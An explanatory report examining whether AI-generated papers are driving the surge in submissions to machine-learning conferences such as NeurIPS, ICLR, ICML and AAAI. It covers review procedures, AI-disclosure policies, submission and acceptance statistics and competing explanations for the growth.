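# Are AI-generated manuscripts flooding peer review? The evidence from machine-learning conferences

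## How conference review works and what "AI-generated" can mean

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before it counts as published. In machine learning, the part of computer science concerned with systems that learn from data, volunteers do most of this judging for a handful of annual conferences. Their workload has grown a great deal. *Position* (Wei, Holt and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, rose from 1,678 in 2014 to 17,491 in 2024. Many organisers now blame part of the recent rise on papers written by large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Whether they are right depends partly on how reviewing works and partly on what counts as an AI-written paper, which is not always clear.

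### Why machine learning publishes at conferences

Most sciences use journals as the place of record and conferences for discussion, but in computer science the conference paper is the main form of publication. In *Revisiting the Publication Culture in Computing Research* (2010), the computer scientist Moshe Vardi wrote that he knew of no other scientific community that treats conference papers this way.

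Speed is the usual explanation for computer science's reliance on conferences. Lance Fortnow argued in Communications of the ACM in 2009 that a young discipline without long traditions needed its results reviewed and circulated quickly, and that it developed in the jet age, when getting to a conference no longer took longer than the conference itself. Vardi relayed a complaint that most computing journals took at least a year to reach a decision, and blamed the editors and referees, who had no sharp deadline to meet. An editor of the Journal of the ACM wrote in Communications of the ACM that the papers this editor had handled in six months would have taken decades at the journal's pace.

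Publishing at conferences then became a career rule. In a 1999 memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, the Computing Research Association told universities that the field prefers conference publication. Amato, Daescu and colleagues renewed that advice for the association in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025), noting that conferences are generally very competitive and giving acceptance rates (accepted papers divided by submissions) below 20% as an example. In *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination* (Communications of the ACM, 2011), Joseph Halpern and David Parkes observed that a leading conference gives a computer scientist both a certificate of quality and an audience. Hiring committees look for that certificate, so researchers have a strong reason, unrelated to AI, to submit papers and keep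 submitting them.

Six conferences supply most of the evidence on the recent rise:

- NeurIPS (Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) covers machine learning in general, along with neighbours such as neuroscience and robotics.
- ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) has a similar scope. In 2026 ICML let authors choose whether reviewers could make limited use of LLMs on their papers.
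- ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) centres on deep learning and puts every submission and review on the public web.
- CVPR (Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition) deals with images and video. CVPR never publishes its reviews.
- ACL (the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics) deals with human language. Its authors send papers to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing pool that several conferences share.
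- AAAI (the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) covers the whole of AI, including work outside machine learning.

### One paper, from abstract to decision

For the 2027 ICLR meeting, for example, authors had to register an abstract by 11 September 2026 and upload the full paper by 16 September. Reviewers use the abstracts to bid, or say which papers they would like to read. Some authors register an abstract but never finish the paper, so the number of abstracts can be well above the number of submissions (full papers entered for review by the deadline). Others register an empty abstract to hold a place. ICLR deletes these, and AAAI deletes abstracts it calls "vacuous" and bars their authors from submitting the full paper.

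Organisers then reject some papers without a full review, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the paper's quality. This step is known as desk rejection. At ICLR the grounds include a main text longer than nine pages and any detail that reveals who the authors are, since authors and reviewers are not supposed to know each other's identity. ICLR also rejects a paper if at least one of its authors is qualified to review but none registers as a reciprocal reviewer, meaning a qualified author who must review in return for submitting. NeurIPS (2026) reserves the right to desk-reject a paper late in the process if one of its authors was grossly negligent in reviewing other people's work.

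Software then assigns the surviving papers to reviewers, using the bids and excluding people with a conflict of interest, such as a recent co-author or a colleague at the same institution. The reviewers in this ICLR round had about six weeks. Reviewers write comments and give scores. At NeurIPS, for instance, a reviewer rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, gives an overall score from 1 to 6, and states how confident they are in their judgement. Reviewing a paper properly requires checking its claims. In a post on its submission policies, ICLR says a paper's correctness is mostly objective but sometimes hugely laborious to verify, while its significance is entirely subjective.

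Authors then reply, under rules that differ a good deal. ICLR released its reviews on 29 October and let authors answer in public and revise the paper until 11 November. NeurIPS allows up to 10,000 characters in answer to each review and no revision. CVPR allows one page. AAAI (2026) rejects papers with sufficiently negative first-round reviews before their authors can reply at all, and gives the remainder extra reviewers. (Its process page lists three reviewers for the first round; AAAI's call for papers describes two reviews plus one AI-generated review that does not count towards the decision.)

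An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviewers on a batch of papers, makes the decision. The area chair reads the reviews and replies, leads a private discussion, and writes a "meta-review" that explains the recommendation. Scores alone do not determine the outcome. A NeurIPS area chair may overrule unanimous reviewers but should then write a justification as thorough as a full review. CVPR has its area chairs confer in groups of three. More senior chairs check the results for consistency. ICLR is due to send authors its decisions on 9 December, twelve weeks after the deadline.

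Conferences reject most papers, but most authors can submit them again. ICLR lets authors send a rejected paper elsewhere, "modified or not", although the rejected version stays online with its reviews and its authors' names. NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper only if the authors ask. ACL Rolling Review is stricter. Authors who resubmit there must link to the earlier version and answer each criticism, and a paper with the lowest meta-review score can never be resubmitted there. ACL considers papers that are not accepted to the main programme for a second publication called Findings, and CVPR started its own Findings track in 2026 expressly to reduce resubmissions.

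Authors may not have one paper under review at two conferences at once, so they submit it to one conference after another. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set notification for 24 September, eight days after the ICLR deadline. An author who expected a rejection from NeurIPS could withdraw in time to submit to ICLR, but one who waited for the rejection had to submit to a later conference. Either way, the same paper counts as a submission at more than one venue. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list resubmission among the strains on reviewers for this reason.

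### How much of a paper AI can make

Authors use LLMs for anything from correcting a comma to producing an entire study. The table gives an example of each level of use, along with the disclosure requested under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*.

| What the AI does | Example | Disclosure at ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | A student asks an LLM to correct articles and verb endings in a finished paragraph. | Recommended |
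| Translation | A researcher writes the methods section in Korean and has an LLM put it into English. | Required |
| Heavy rewriting | An author pastes in a rough draft. The claims stay the same, but hardly a sentence survives. | Recommended |
| Drafting from a person's results | A team supplies its tables and notes, and an LLM writes the introduction and discussion. | Recommended; required if the LLM also interprets the results |
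| Making the whole paper | Someone types in a topic. An automated system picks a hypothesis, writes and runs the code, and returns a formatted paper. | Required |

Disclosure rules do not necessarily get stricter as AI contributes more to a paper. ICLR requires disclosure when AI translates a methods section, but only recommends it when AI drafts an introduction. ACL Rolling Review exempts proofreading and predictive typing from disclosure, while NeurIPS lets authors use any tool to prepare a paper as long as they take responsibility for its contents. Readers therefore learn very little from a statement that says only that the authors "used AI".

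Two terms divide the range of AI use roughly in half. In an AI-assisted paper, the research and claims come from people, who used AI to edit, translate, code or draft. In an AI-generated paper, the text comes mostly from AI, and perhaps the ideas and experiments do too. Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish a manuscript that people conceived and an LLM polished from one whose scientific content AI produced with minimal human input. An important borderline case is a paper that an LLM drafted from a team's own results, which counts as AI-generated by its text but AI-assisted by its research.

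The ladder is also of little use for describing research that AI carried out and a person wrote up. An author can have an LLM propose the hypothesis or supply the key step of a proof, then write every word of the paper themselves. AI-text detectors estimate from a passage's wording whether an LLM wrote it, so they can miss such a paper entirely and flag the Korean researcher's.

These uses became practical at different times. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, which let anyone with a browser have a paragraph corrected, translated, rewritten or drafted. Systems that carry out the research came later. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, which combined idea generation, coding, experiments and write-up in one automated process. General-purpose coding agents, meaning LLMs that run programs and act on the results over many steps, spread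 during 2025. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, one of the best known, in February of that year.

Conferences are named for the year they meet, but their submission deadlines often fall in the year before, which matters when comparing these dates with conference statistics. Papers for ICLR 2023 were due in September 2022 and papers for CVPR 2023 in mid-November 2022, so ChatGPT did not affect either conference's submission total. Automated research systems can explain little, if any, of the growth before the second half of 2024.

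### AI-generated is not the same as low-effort

A low-effort submission is a paper that its authors sent in without doing the work needed to make it useful or sound. People can produce one without AI. Thirteen years before ChatGPT, Fortnow complained in Communications of the ACM about "least-publishable units", papers with just enough in them to get into a conference. Suppose a laboratory splits one modest experiment into two nearly identical papers, and a student writes both without AI. Two sets of reviewers then have to read one small result. NeurIPS calls this practice "thin slicing" and may reject both papers. ICLR (2025) announced that it was preparing severe consequences for authors who submit multiple very similar versions of a paper, regardless of how they produced the text.

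A team might spend a year on experiments, give an LLM the logs, and have it write all nine pages. Two of the authors might then check every number against the logs and look up every reference. Most of the text would be AI-generated, but the paper would still have taken a lot of work. ICLR's sample disclosure statement describes similar checking, with two authors verifying and testing code that an LLM wrote.

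Still, AI generation and low quality are probably related. Producing something that looked like a research paper used to take weeks and some knowledge of the field, which discouraged people with nothing to report. ICLR argues that this barrier is now much lower because AI can make "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot verify any of the main claims. The same post uses the phrase "low-quality / AI-generated content", which seems to treat the two as the same thing. Detector scores alone cannot show how closely they are related, because that also requires a separate measure of quality.

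### Two claims in the word "flood"

People who say that AI papers are flooding peer review may mean that AI generated a large share of the submissions, or that more papers arrive than qualified reviewers can judge. They often mean both, but either can be true without the other.

Take a conference that gives each paper four reviews and asks each reviewer to write four. It needs one qualified reviewer for every paper. If the number of papers doubles because twice as many students have entered the field, and the pool of qualified reviewers stays as it was, the conference has half the reviewers it needs, even if nobody has touched an LLM. If instead the number of papers stays level while half the authors start having their text drafted by an LLM, the conference has a great deal of machine-made text and the same number of reviews to find. (The reviews might become harder to write, which is a separate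 worry.)

ICLR's organisers make a version of both claims and distinguish them more clearly than most. They first say that expert reviewers are scarce because a fast-growing field has many more newcomers than experts. They add that much of the growth came before AI tools could play a substantive role in research. They then say that AI has made the existing shortage worse.

The reviewer shortage can grow even without AI. Under its reciprocal-reviewer rule, ICLR asks for someone to review at least three other papers for every submission with a qualified author. If a submission needs three reviews, this roughly offsets them. A submission from complete newcomers needs as many reviews but provides no reviewer, so it adds to the shortage however carefully it was written.

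In May 2026, ACL Rolling Review increased the reviewing duties of submitting authors. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* page attributes the change to a substantial increase in submissions. Since October, ACL Rolling Review has also capped submissions at the number its reviewers can handle, and the cap applies whether or not a paper was written with AI.

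## Submissions and acceptance rates at the main conferences since 2019

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 30,709 in 2026. Its annual total rose by about 6,200 over the four years to 2024, and by about 15,000 over the next two. The other conferences with comparable figures have sped up as well. ICLR went from 11,603 submissions for its 2025 meeting to 19,525 for 2026, and unofficial reports put the 2027 total near 60,000. (Submissions to arXiv, the server where researchers post papers without waiting for review, have doubled in two years, Gault (2026) reported.)

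| Meeting | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | – | – | Official |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | – | – | Second-hand |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | about 4,040 | 25.8% | Second-hand |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% | Official |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | 7,900 | 25.7% | Second-hand |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 31.9% | Official |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% | Official |
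| ICLR 2027 | about 60,000 | due 9 December | – | Second-hand |
| ICML 2026 | 23,918 | 6,352 | 26.6% | Second-hand |
| AAAI 2025 | about 15,000 (initial) | – | – | Second-hand |
| AAAI 2026 | 23,680 (over 30,000 initial) | 4,167 | 17.6% | Second-hand |

A dash or a missing year means only that the table gives no number. The conferences do keep records. NeurIPS, for example, lists an official fact sheet for every year from 2021 to 2025. The table has no rows for CVPR or ACL, none for ICML before 2026, and none for any conference in 2019, 2022 or 2023. Any comparison of the years up to 2024 with later years therefore uses mostly NeurIPS figures.

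The official NeurIPS figures come from the post *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). The ICLR figures come from the conference's fact sheet (ICLR, 2026), which counts 5,357 accepted papers, and from *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026), which counts 5,355. The table uses 5,355, but the difference is too small to matter.

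Most of the second-hand figures trace back to RIKEN AIP, a Japanese research centre that posts each conference's totals next to a list of its own accepted papers. The figures for NeurIPS 2024 (RIKEN AIP, 2024), AAAI 2026 (RIKEN AIP, 2025) and ICML 2026 (RIKEN AIP, 2026) come from these posts. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives the NeurIPS totals for 2021 and 2026, with the 2026 total also taken from RIKEN AIP.

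RIKEN AIP has no part in running these conferences, so its figures need checking. One of its reports can be compared with an official count. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, it listed 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 and, among the accepted papers, 4,525 posters, 688 spotlights and 77 orals. Those three categories add up to 5,290, which matches the chairs' number. Its AAAI page is less accurate. It labels the main-track totals "AAAI-25", although they are far too large for that year, and it gives the software demonstration track an acceptance rate of 17.2% when its own counts (72 accepted out of 253) make 28.5%. The main-track figures are still consistent with each other and with what the AAAI 2026 organisers have published.

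### What counts as a submission

The ICLR 2026 figures show how much the choice of denominator matters. ICLR counted 19,525 valid submissions in the correct format. It then desk-rejected 779, authors withdrew 5,042, and 13,763 received a decision. The same 5,355 accepted papers produce three quite different acceptance rates:

| Papers counted | Number | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| All valid submissions | 19,525 | 27.4% |
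| Submissions that survived desk rejection | 18,746 | 28.6% |
| Papers that received a decision | 13,763 | 38.9% |

ICLR reports an acceptance rate of 27.4%, which is a share of all valid submissions. The sentence giving that figure begins "Of those decisions", so it could easily be misread as a share of the 13,763 papers that received decisions. The rate among those papers, 38.9%, is more useful to an author who wants to know the odds for a paper that stays in to the end. The 27.4% figure is better for comparisons over time, because authors often withdraw papers they expect to be rejected. Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics*, an independent tally built from ICLR's public reviewing site, gives withdrawn papers an average review score of 3.36, against 3.96 for rejected papers and 5.39 for accepted ones. ICLR would presumably have rejected nearly all of the withdrawn papers if they had stayed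 in. If two conferences counted only decisions, the one whose authors withdraw readily would look far less selective than the one whose authors wait for a decision.

ICLR's official counts of desk rejections, withdrawals and decisions add up to 19,584, which is 59 more than the total it reports, possibly because some papers fell into two categories. Paper Copilot lists a larger total, 19,814, and more desk rejections (907). The difference is probably mostly papers that ICLR did not consider valid submissions.

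A third set of ICLR numbers is harder to reconcile. In its post on submission policies, ICLR reported that about 20% of 2026 submissions had no reciprocal reviewer and that a quarter of those were desk-rejected. Out of 19,525 submissions, that would be about 980 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections in the retrospective. The policy post may include papers that failed the format check, which the retrospective leaves out of both its total and its desk rejections.

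None of this changes the growth figures much, as long as the counts for both years come from the same source. Submissions to ICLR grew by 68% between 2025 and 2026 by the conference's own count and by 70% by Paper Copilot's.

The serious errors come from mixing two kinds of count, most clearly at AAAI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment with AI-written reviews at AAAI 2026, reports more than 30,000 initial submissions, up from approximately 15,000 the year before, and 22,977 papers that entered full review. RIKEN AIP's total of 23,680 is much closer to the second figure, so AAAI had probably removed most of the incomplete or ineligible papers before that count. The 4,167 acceptances are less than 14% of initial submissions, 17.6% of RIKEN AIP's total, or 18.1% of the papers that got a full review. Initial submissions doubled,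 but comparing the 22,977 reviewed papers of 2026 with the 15,000 initial submissions of 2025 would show growth of only 53%.

NeurIPS poses a different complication because it now has several tracks. Besides its main track, it runs one for datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) and another for position papers, which argue for a view. Each has its own committee and criteria. The table's totals for 2024, 2025 and 2026 cover only the main track. For NeurIPS 2024, Wei and colleagues give a figure of 17,491, which is 1,820 higher than RIKEN AIP's 15,671. The datasets track probably accounts for the difference, as it drew nearly 2,000 papers the following year. The rise from 15,671 to 21,575 is 38%. Both 2024 figures are sound, but starting from 17,491 would reduce the rise to 23% and hide much of the acceleration.

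NeurIPS (2025) also published a fact sheet that seems to combine the tracks in some rows and separate them in others. It lists three tracks, but its 21,575 submissions are all from the main track. Its 5,290 "posters" are all the accepted main-track papers, including those also presented as talks, so adding the 87 orals from the line above would count some papers twice. The main track had only 77 orals, so the 87 presumably include talks from another track. The sheet also lists 21,921 technical reviewers, more than the 20,518 whom the main-track chairs thank in their post. Dividing the sheet's submissions by its reviewers would therefore compare papers from one track with reviewers probably drawn from several.

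Abandoned abstracts can also inflate a count if it circulates between the abstract deadline and the full-paper deadline. Press reports and social media posts seldom specify which stage they describe. In May, after the decisions, RIKEN AIP reported 23,918 submissions to ICML 2026, while the news story *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science* gives "more than 24,000". Both figures may be correct for the day they were counted.

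Independent tallies can omit rejected papers. The "Reject" column in Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics* covers only papers whose authors agreed to public release. This makes little difference at ICLR, which keeps rejected papers online. At NeurIPS, where publishing a rejected paper is optional, an acceptance rate computed from public papers would be much too high.

Of the six conferences, ACL is the hardest to count. Authors first submit a paper to one of the periodic cycles of ACL Rolling Review. After receiving reviews, they decide whether to commit the paper and its reviews to ACL or to another conference that draws on the same pool. As an invented example, suppose a cycle receives 10,000 papers, authors commit 6,000 of them to ACL, and ACL accepts 1,500 for its main programme and 1,200 for Findings, its second publication. The main programme's acceptance rate is 25% of committed papers,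 or 15% of all papers in the cycle. Including Findings raises these rates to 45% and 27%. All four rates are defensible, but a time series that switched between them would show a rise or fall that didn't happen.

A paper revised and resubmitted in a second cycle counts twice in the pool's yearly total but may reach ACL only once. Papers can also reach ACL from an earlier cycle than the one nearest the conference, so a single cycle's total may not match the number of papers that ACL considered. CVPR's acceptance rates from 2026 on will be comparable with earlier ones only if they exclude its new Findings track.

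Submission caps will make these figures a weaker measure of demand. When ACL Rolling Review reaches its cap, the submission count reflects the size of the reviewing pool rather than the number of papers authors wanted to submit.

### Growth rates

NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. They grew by a factor of 2.28 over five years, which is an average annual growth rate of about 18% (the fifth root of 2.28 is 1.179). In 2026, submissions rose 42%, to 30,709.

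The faster growth at NeurIPS began with the papers due in May 2025, a year earlier than the comparison of 18% with 42% suggests. The 18% is an average over years that differed a great deal. Submissions fell by 3.6% in 2021, then recovered, and growth averaged 13% a year from 2020 to 2024. In 2025 they rose by 38%. Measured from the low point of 2021, growth to 2024 averaged 20% a year, still well below the 2025 rate.

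| NeurIPS, period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 33% |
| 2020–2024 | 13% |
| 2024–2025 | 38% |
| 2025–2026 | 42% |

The first row uses the 1,678 submissions that Wei and colleagues report for 2014. NeurIPS submissions grew by a third every year for six years before ChatGPT existed, so 40% growth is less unusual than it may seem. In percentage terms, the last two years look like a return to the pace of the 2010s, or somewhat above it, after a period of slower growth.

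Annual submissions to NeurIPS rose by about 7,800 over the six years to 2020, and by 9,134 in 2026 alone. The absolute increase is more relevant to reviewers' workload, but the percentage increase is usually more informative about the cause, since a field that recruits students in proportion to its size will grow by a steady percentage. If NeurIPS had kept growing at 13% a year after 2024, it would have received about 20,200 submissions in 2026, roughly 10,500 fewer than it did. This excess does not show how many of the extra papers were due to AI, and it depends on the assumed trend, falling to about 8,200 if the 20% annual growth measured from 2021 is used instead.

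Submissions to ICLR rose more steeply. They grew 68% in one year, from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026. If the 2027 total is 60,000, they grew 207% the following year. That would make the 2027 total 5.2 times the 2025 total, an average growth of 127% a year.

Since the year in a conference's name is often not the year its papers were due, sorting the meetings by deadline gives a better view of the timing:

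| Full papers due | Meeting | Growth on the previous meeting |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | NeurIPS 2025 | 38% |
| August 2025 | AAAI 2026 | about 100% |
| September 2025 | ICLR 2026 | 68% |
| January 2026 | ICML 2026 | about 100% |
| May 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 | 42% |
| September 2026 | ICLR 2027 | about 200% |

(The ICML entry relies on *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*, which puts the 2026 total at more than double that of 2025. The AAAI entry compares initial submissions in both years.)

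All of these growth rates are high, but they are uneven. Submissions to NeurIPS 2026 grew by less than half the percentage that ICML's had four months earlier, even though the two conferences cover much the same subjects and draw on many of the same authors. Whatever is driving the rise does not affect each conference equally. Using all of the available conferences seems better than relying on any one, since the rise looks dramatic at AAAI or ICLR and milder at NeurIPS.

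The four conferences with deadlines between August 2025 and May 2026 received 97,832 submissions in total. Some papers were resubmitted from one conference to another, so the number of distinct papers was lower, perhaps much lower.

Attendance offers a rough check from outside the submission system, and at ICLR it has moved differently from submissions. ICLR recorded 2,600 participants in 2019 and 6,533 in 2024, with swings in between as the meeting went online for three years and then to Kigali. Participation reached 11,137 in 2025 and fell to 9,954 in 2026, a drop of 11% in the year that submissions rose by 68%. This is at most weak evidence that the extra papers did not come with a matching number of committed researchers, because people decide whether to attend partly on the cost of flights and the difficulty of getting a visa, and an author whose paper was rejected has less reason to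 go.

### The ICLR 2027 total

There is no official submission total for ICLR 2027, but reports agree on roughly 60,000. Hiemstra (2026) gave that number in a social media post on 8 October, with a screenshot of a post by another researcher, Denny Zhou, who wrote that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all the previous meetings, from 2013 to 2026, combined. Arbuzov and colleagues write that submissions "look set to exceed 60,000", citing a *Nature* news article of 13 October. These reports may well share a single origin, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

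Zhou's comparison can be tested against ICLR's own figures. The screenshot includes a table of submissions by year, and the accompanying text description runs from 67 submissions in 2013 to 55,972 in 2026. The second number is almost certainly the running total for all fourteen meetings, since ICLR counted only 19,525 submissions in 2026. Subtracting the official counts for 2025 and 2026 leaves about 24,800 for the twelve meetings from 2013 to 2024, or roughly 2,000 a meeting, which is believable for a conference that started with 67. On that reading, Zhou's claim holds, since 60,000 is more than 55,972, and the 2025 and 2026 meetings together received more submissions than the previous twelve combined.

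It is unclear whether the 60,000 refers to abstracts or full papers. ICLR's published dates for this round conflict. The call for papers planned 18 September for abstracts and 25 September for full papers, while another timetable lists 11 and 16 September. Hiemstra's post appeared well after all four dates and calls them "paper submissions", so the number could refer to full papers. However, whoever first compiled it may still have included abandoned abstracts.

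The choice of deadline also affects whether ICLR could receive papers that NeurIPS had just rejected. With a deadline on the 25th, authors whom NeurIPS rejected on schedule, on 24 September, had about a day to upload the same paper to ICLR, provided they had registered an abstract in time. They could not have done this with a deadline on the 16th.

The final official count could well be lower. ICLR set quotas for this round on how many papers an author could submit, and warned that it would desk-reject papers at random until every author was within quota. The total could therefore depend on whether ICLR counts before or after those rejections. Withdrawals could also reduce the number of papers that reach a decision. In 2026 about 70% of valid submissions stayed in until the decision. The same share of 60,000 would leave about 42,000 papers, more than twice the total submitted the previous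 year.

Even if the reports overstated the total by half and the true number was 40,000, submissions to ICLR would still have doubled in a year. The reports are not precise enough to show whether growth was 207% or 180%.

### Acceptance rates

NeurIPS continued to accept about a quarter of its submissions from 2024 to 2026, while the number of submissions nearly doubled. Its acceptance rate was 25.8% in 2024, 24.5% in 2025 and 25.7% in 2026. NeurIPS describes the 2025 rate as "on par with that of previous years".

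ICLR's acceptance rate changed more, falling from 31.9% in 2025 to 27.4% in 2026. At the old rate, ICLR would have accepted about 6,230 papers in 2026, nearly 900 more than it did. Partway through the discussion of the 2026 papers, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing software and released the identities of authors and reviewers. ICLR then reset every score to its value before the authors' replies and assigned each paper a new area chair. This disruption seems unlikely to have caused the lower rate, because ICLR found that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that of earlier years.

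The table has only one acceptance rate each for ICML (26.6%) and AAAI (17.6%), which is too little to establish a range. On these figures, AAAI is the most selective of the four conferences. The other three have 2026 acceptance rates between 25.7% and 27.4%.

Acceptance rates have stayed steady because the conferences have accepted far more papers. NeurIPS accepted about 4,040 papers in 2024 and 7,900 in 2026, almost twice as many, while its acceptance rate barely changed. The 2026 total equals more than four-fifths of all submissions to NeurIPS in 2020. If NeurIPS had accepted only as many papers in 2026 as in 2024, its acceptance rate would have been 13%.

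Venue size, the obvious limit on such growth, does not appear to have set the acceptance rate at NeurIPS in 2025. Some members of the community suspected that NeurIPS had rejected good papers for lack of space. The chairs replied that they had monitored capacity, that the number of accepted papers was comfortably below it, and that space had played a negligible part compared with scientific merit. By their account, the rate resulted from case-by-case decisions, in which senior area chairs and area chairs worked through borderline papers and papers whose scores did not match the recommendation. They do not mention a target. Still, thousands of separate judgements would be unlikely to produce nearly the same rate three years running if nobody had a rate in mind. Committees that know the usual rate may well aim for it, which is one reason why a steady rate is weak evidence of the quality of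 the papers.

ICLR will face this choice on a much larger scale when it announces its 2027 decisions. If it accepts 27.4% of 60,000 submissions, it will have about 16,400 papers, three times as many as in 2026. If it accepts the same number as in 2026, its acceptance rate will be about 9%. If it accepts twice that number, the rate will be about 18%, close to AAAI's. Withdrawals will not change these percentages if ICLR still divides by all valid submissions, but heavy desk rejection before the official count would raise them.

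At a constant acceptance rate, the number of unsuccessful papers also grows in proportion to submissions. At NeurIPS, about 11,600 papers were rejected or withdrawn in 2024 and about 22,800 in 2026. Across the four meetings with deadlines between August 2025 and May 2026, 23,774 submissions were accepted and 74,058 were not, and most of those 74,058 could be submitted again.

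## Four explanations of the rise

Researchers and conference organisers give four main explanations for the rise in submissions. Some say the field has grown, some say AI lets researchers work faster, and some say AI lets people submit papers they never checked. A few care less about where the papers come from and blame a review system that spends the same effort on every paper. Most accept parts of the other explanations and disagree mainly about how much each one contributes.

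### A growing field

Kim, Lee and Lee (2025) argue in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* that interest in AI from universities, governments and companies has brought far more people into research. Those people need grants, and keeping a grant often requires publishing frequently at top conferences, so each new research group submits papers regularly. Pressure to publish also leads some authors to submit unfinished work so they can use the reviews to improve it, which Kim and colleagues call "review shopping". None of this requires authors to use AI, although Kim and colleagues add that LLMs make papers easier to write.

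*The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) splits the growth in papers into growth in the number of faculty and growth in papers per person. It uses CSRankings, a database of computer science faculty and their publications, and counts a professor who works in several areas as a fraction of a person in each. Over the decade to 2024, the number of AI faculty nearly doubled and papers per person more than doubled, so the number of papers roughly quadrupled. Both measures stayed fairly level in other areas of computing. The data cover published papers by faculty, so they leave out rejected submissions and most research done in companies.

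AI publications over that decade fit an exponential curve closely. This is good evidence for this explanation, since a field that recruits in proportion to its size should grow exponentially. NeurIPS submissions also grew by about a third a year on average between 2014 and 2020, well before ChatGPT.

The explanation fits 2025 and 2026 less well. Training a researcher takes years, so the usual supply of students cannot double a conference's submissions in twelve months. Either many people must have arrived from other fields, or authors must have started submitting more often. Resubmission alone would not explain a doubling, because if authors resubmit the same share of rejected papers as before, total submissions grow only as fast as new papers.

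### Faster researchers

AI may instead have raised the output of people who were already doing research. The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) makes this case against arXiv's limit of two papers a month per submitter, introduced in October 2026. According to Avasthi, arXiv reasoned that the time needed to write a paper used to limit submissions, that AI had removed this limit, and that a new one should match the hours its volunteer moderators have available. Avasthi objects that the amount of science on record would then depend on the moderators' time rather than on how much science people do.

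According to Avasthi, someone working with AI tools and automated experiments can now get from one question to the next in days instead of months. Avasthi calls the result "still human science" because people choose the questions, judge the results and decide what to try next. If Avasthi is right, more papers mean more research, and a cap slows down the most productive researchers first.

The gain from using LLMs to write papers should be largest for people who write in a second language. Suppose two researchers each need four months for the experiments behind a paper. One takes another month to write it up in English, and the other, who learned English as an adult, takes two. If an LLM cuts the writing to two weeks for both, the first goes from 2.4 papers a year to about 2.7, a gain of 11%, and the second goes from 2.0 to the same 2.7, a gain of 33%. Even if writing took no time, each would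 produce only three papers a year, so doubling either researcher's output would require AI that speeds up the experiments as well.

Some evidence suggests that AI makes researchers more productive. *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science* cites a study in *Science* that found higher productivity among researchers who adopted LLMs. But papers per person would also rise if people were submitting work they had not checked, so a rise cannot show that the extra papers contain extra research.

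Avasthi's argument needs some adjustment to apply to conferences, because arXiv only screens papers, whereas a conference has to give most of them several full reviews and then choose among them. Avasthi wants researchers to share small and unfinished results, including negative ones and dead ends. A preprint server with better software could probably handle many of these, but they would seriously burden conference reviewers even if every one was reported honestly.

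Avasthi acknowledges that junk exists, and in the same post repeats a statement from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers. Avasthi concludes that arXiv should act against those authors and leave everyone else alone.

### Papers nobody checked

The chairs of the position-paper track at NeurIPS 2026 required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. In a post explaining the rule, NeurIPS (2026) concedes that careful use of AI can benefit research, and that an author could in principle verify every line of AI output and use it only to rephrase their own ideas. But a reader cannot tell this author's paper from one that nobody verified. AI text is often "slick" but can differ greatly from what the authors meant, so if the authors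 have not checked it, the reviewers have to. The chairs say that submitting such text "externalises the cost of verifying that work".

This argument is strongest for position papers, where the prose is most of the contribution. It is weaker for experimental papers with public code that anyone can run. The chairs limit their claim about excessive AI writing to "argumentative work".

A group of reviewers has reached a similar conclusion about papers of every kind. Signatories of the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review a paper if its prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They argue that such prose gives reviewers less reason to assume, as they normally do, that the authors chose each claim deliberately and are prepared to defend it. The signatories consider AI prose an imperfect sign of an absent author, and say that better solutions should not depend on detecting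 it.

Two reports suggest that the worry about unchecked AI-generated papers is realistic. *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026) describes giving a coding agent a few existing papers and a generic outline of the research process. After a few hours of computing, the agent could return a plausible submission of the standard expected at workshops, which are smaller and usually less selective than the main conferences. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that authors who had submitted to the journal TMLR (Transactions on Machine Learning Research) could not answer an editor's basic questions, such as what a symbol stands for or which part of the paper supports a claim in the abstract. Raffel's test shows that unchecked papers are easy to make, and the TMLR case shows that some people submit them, but neither shows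 how many there are.

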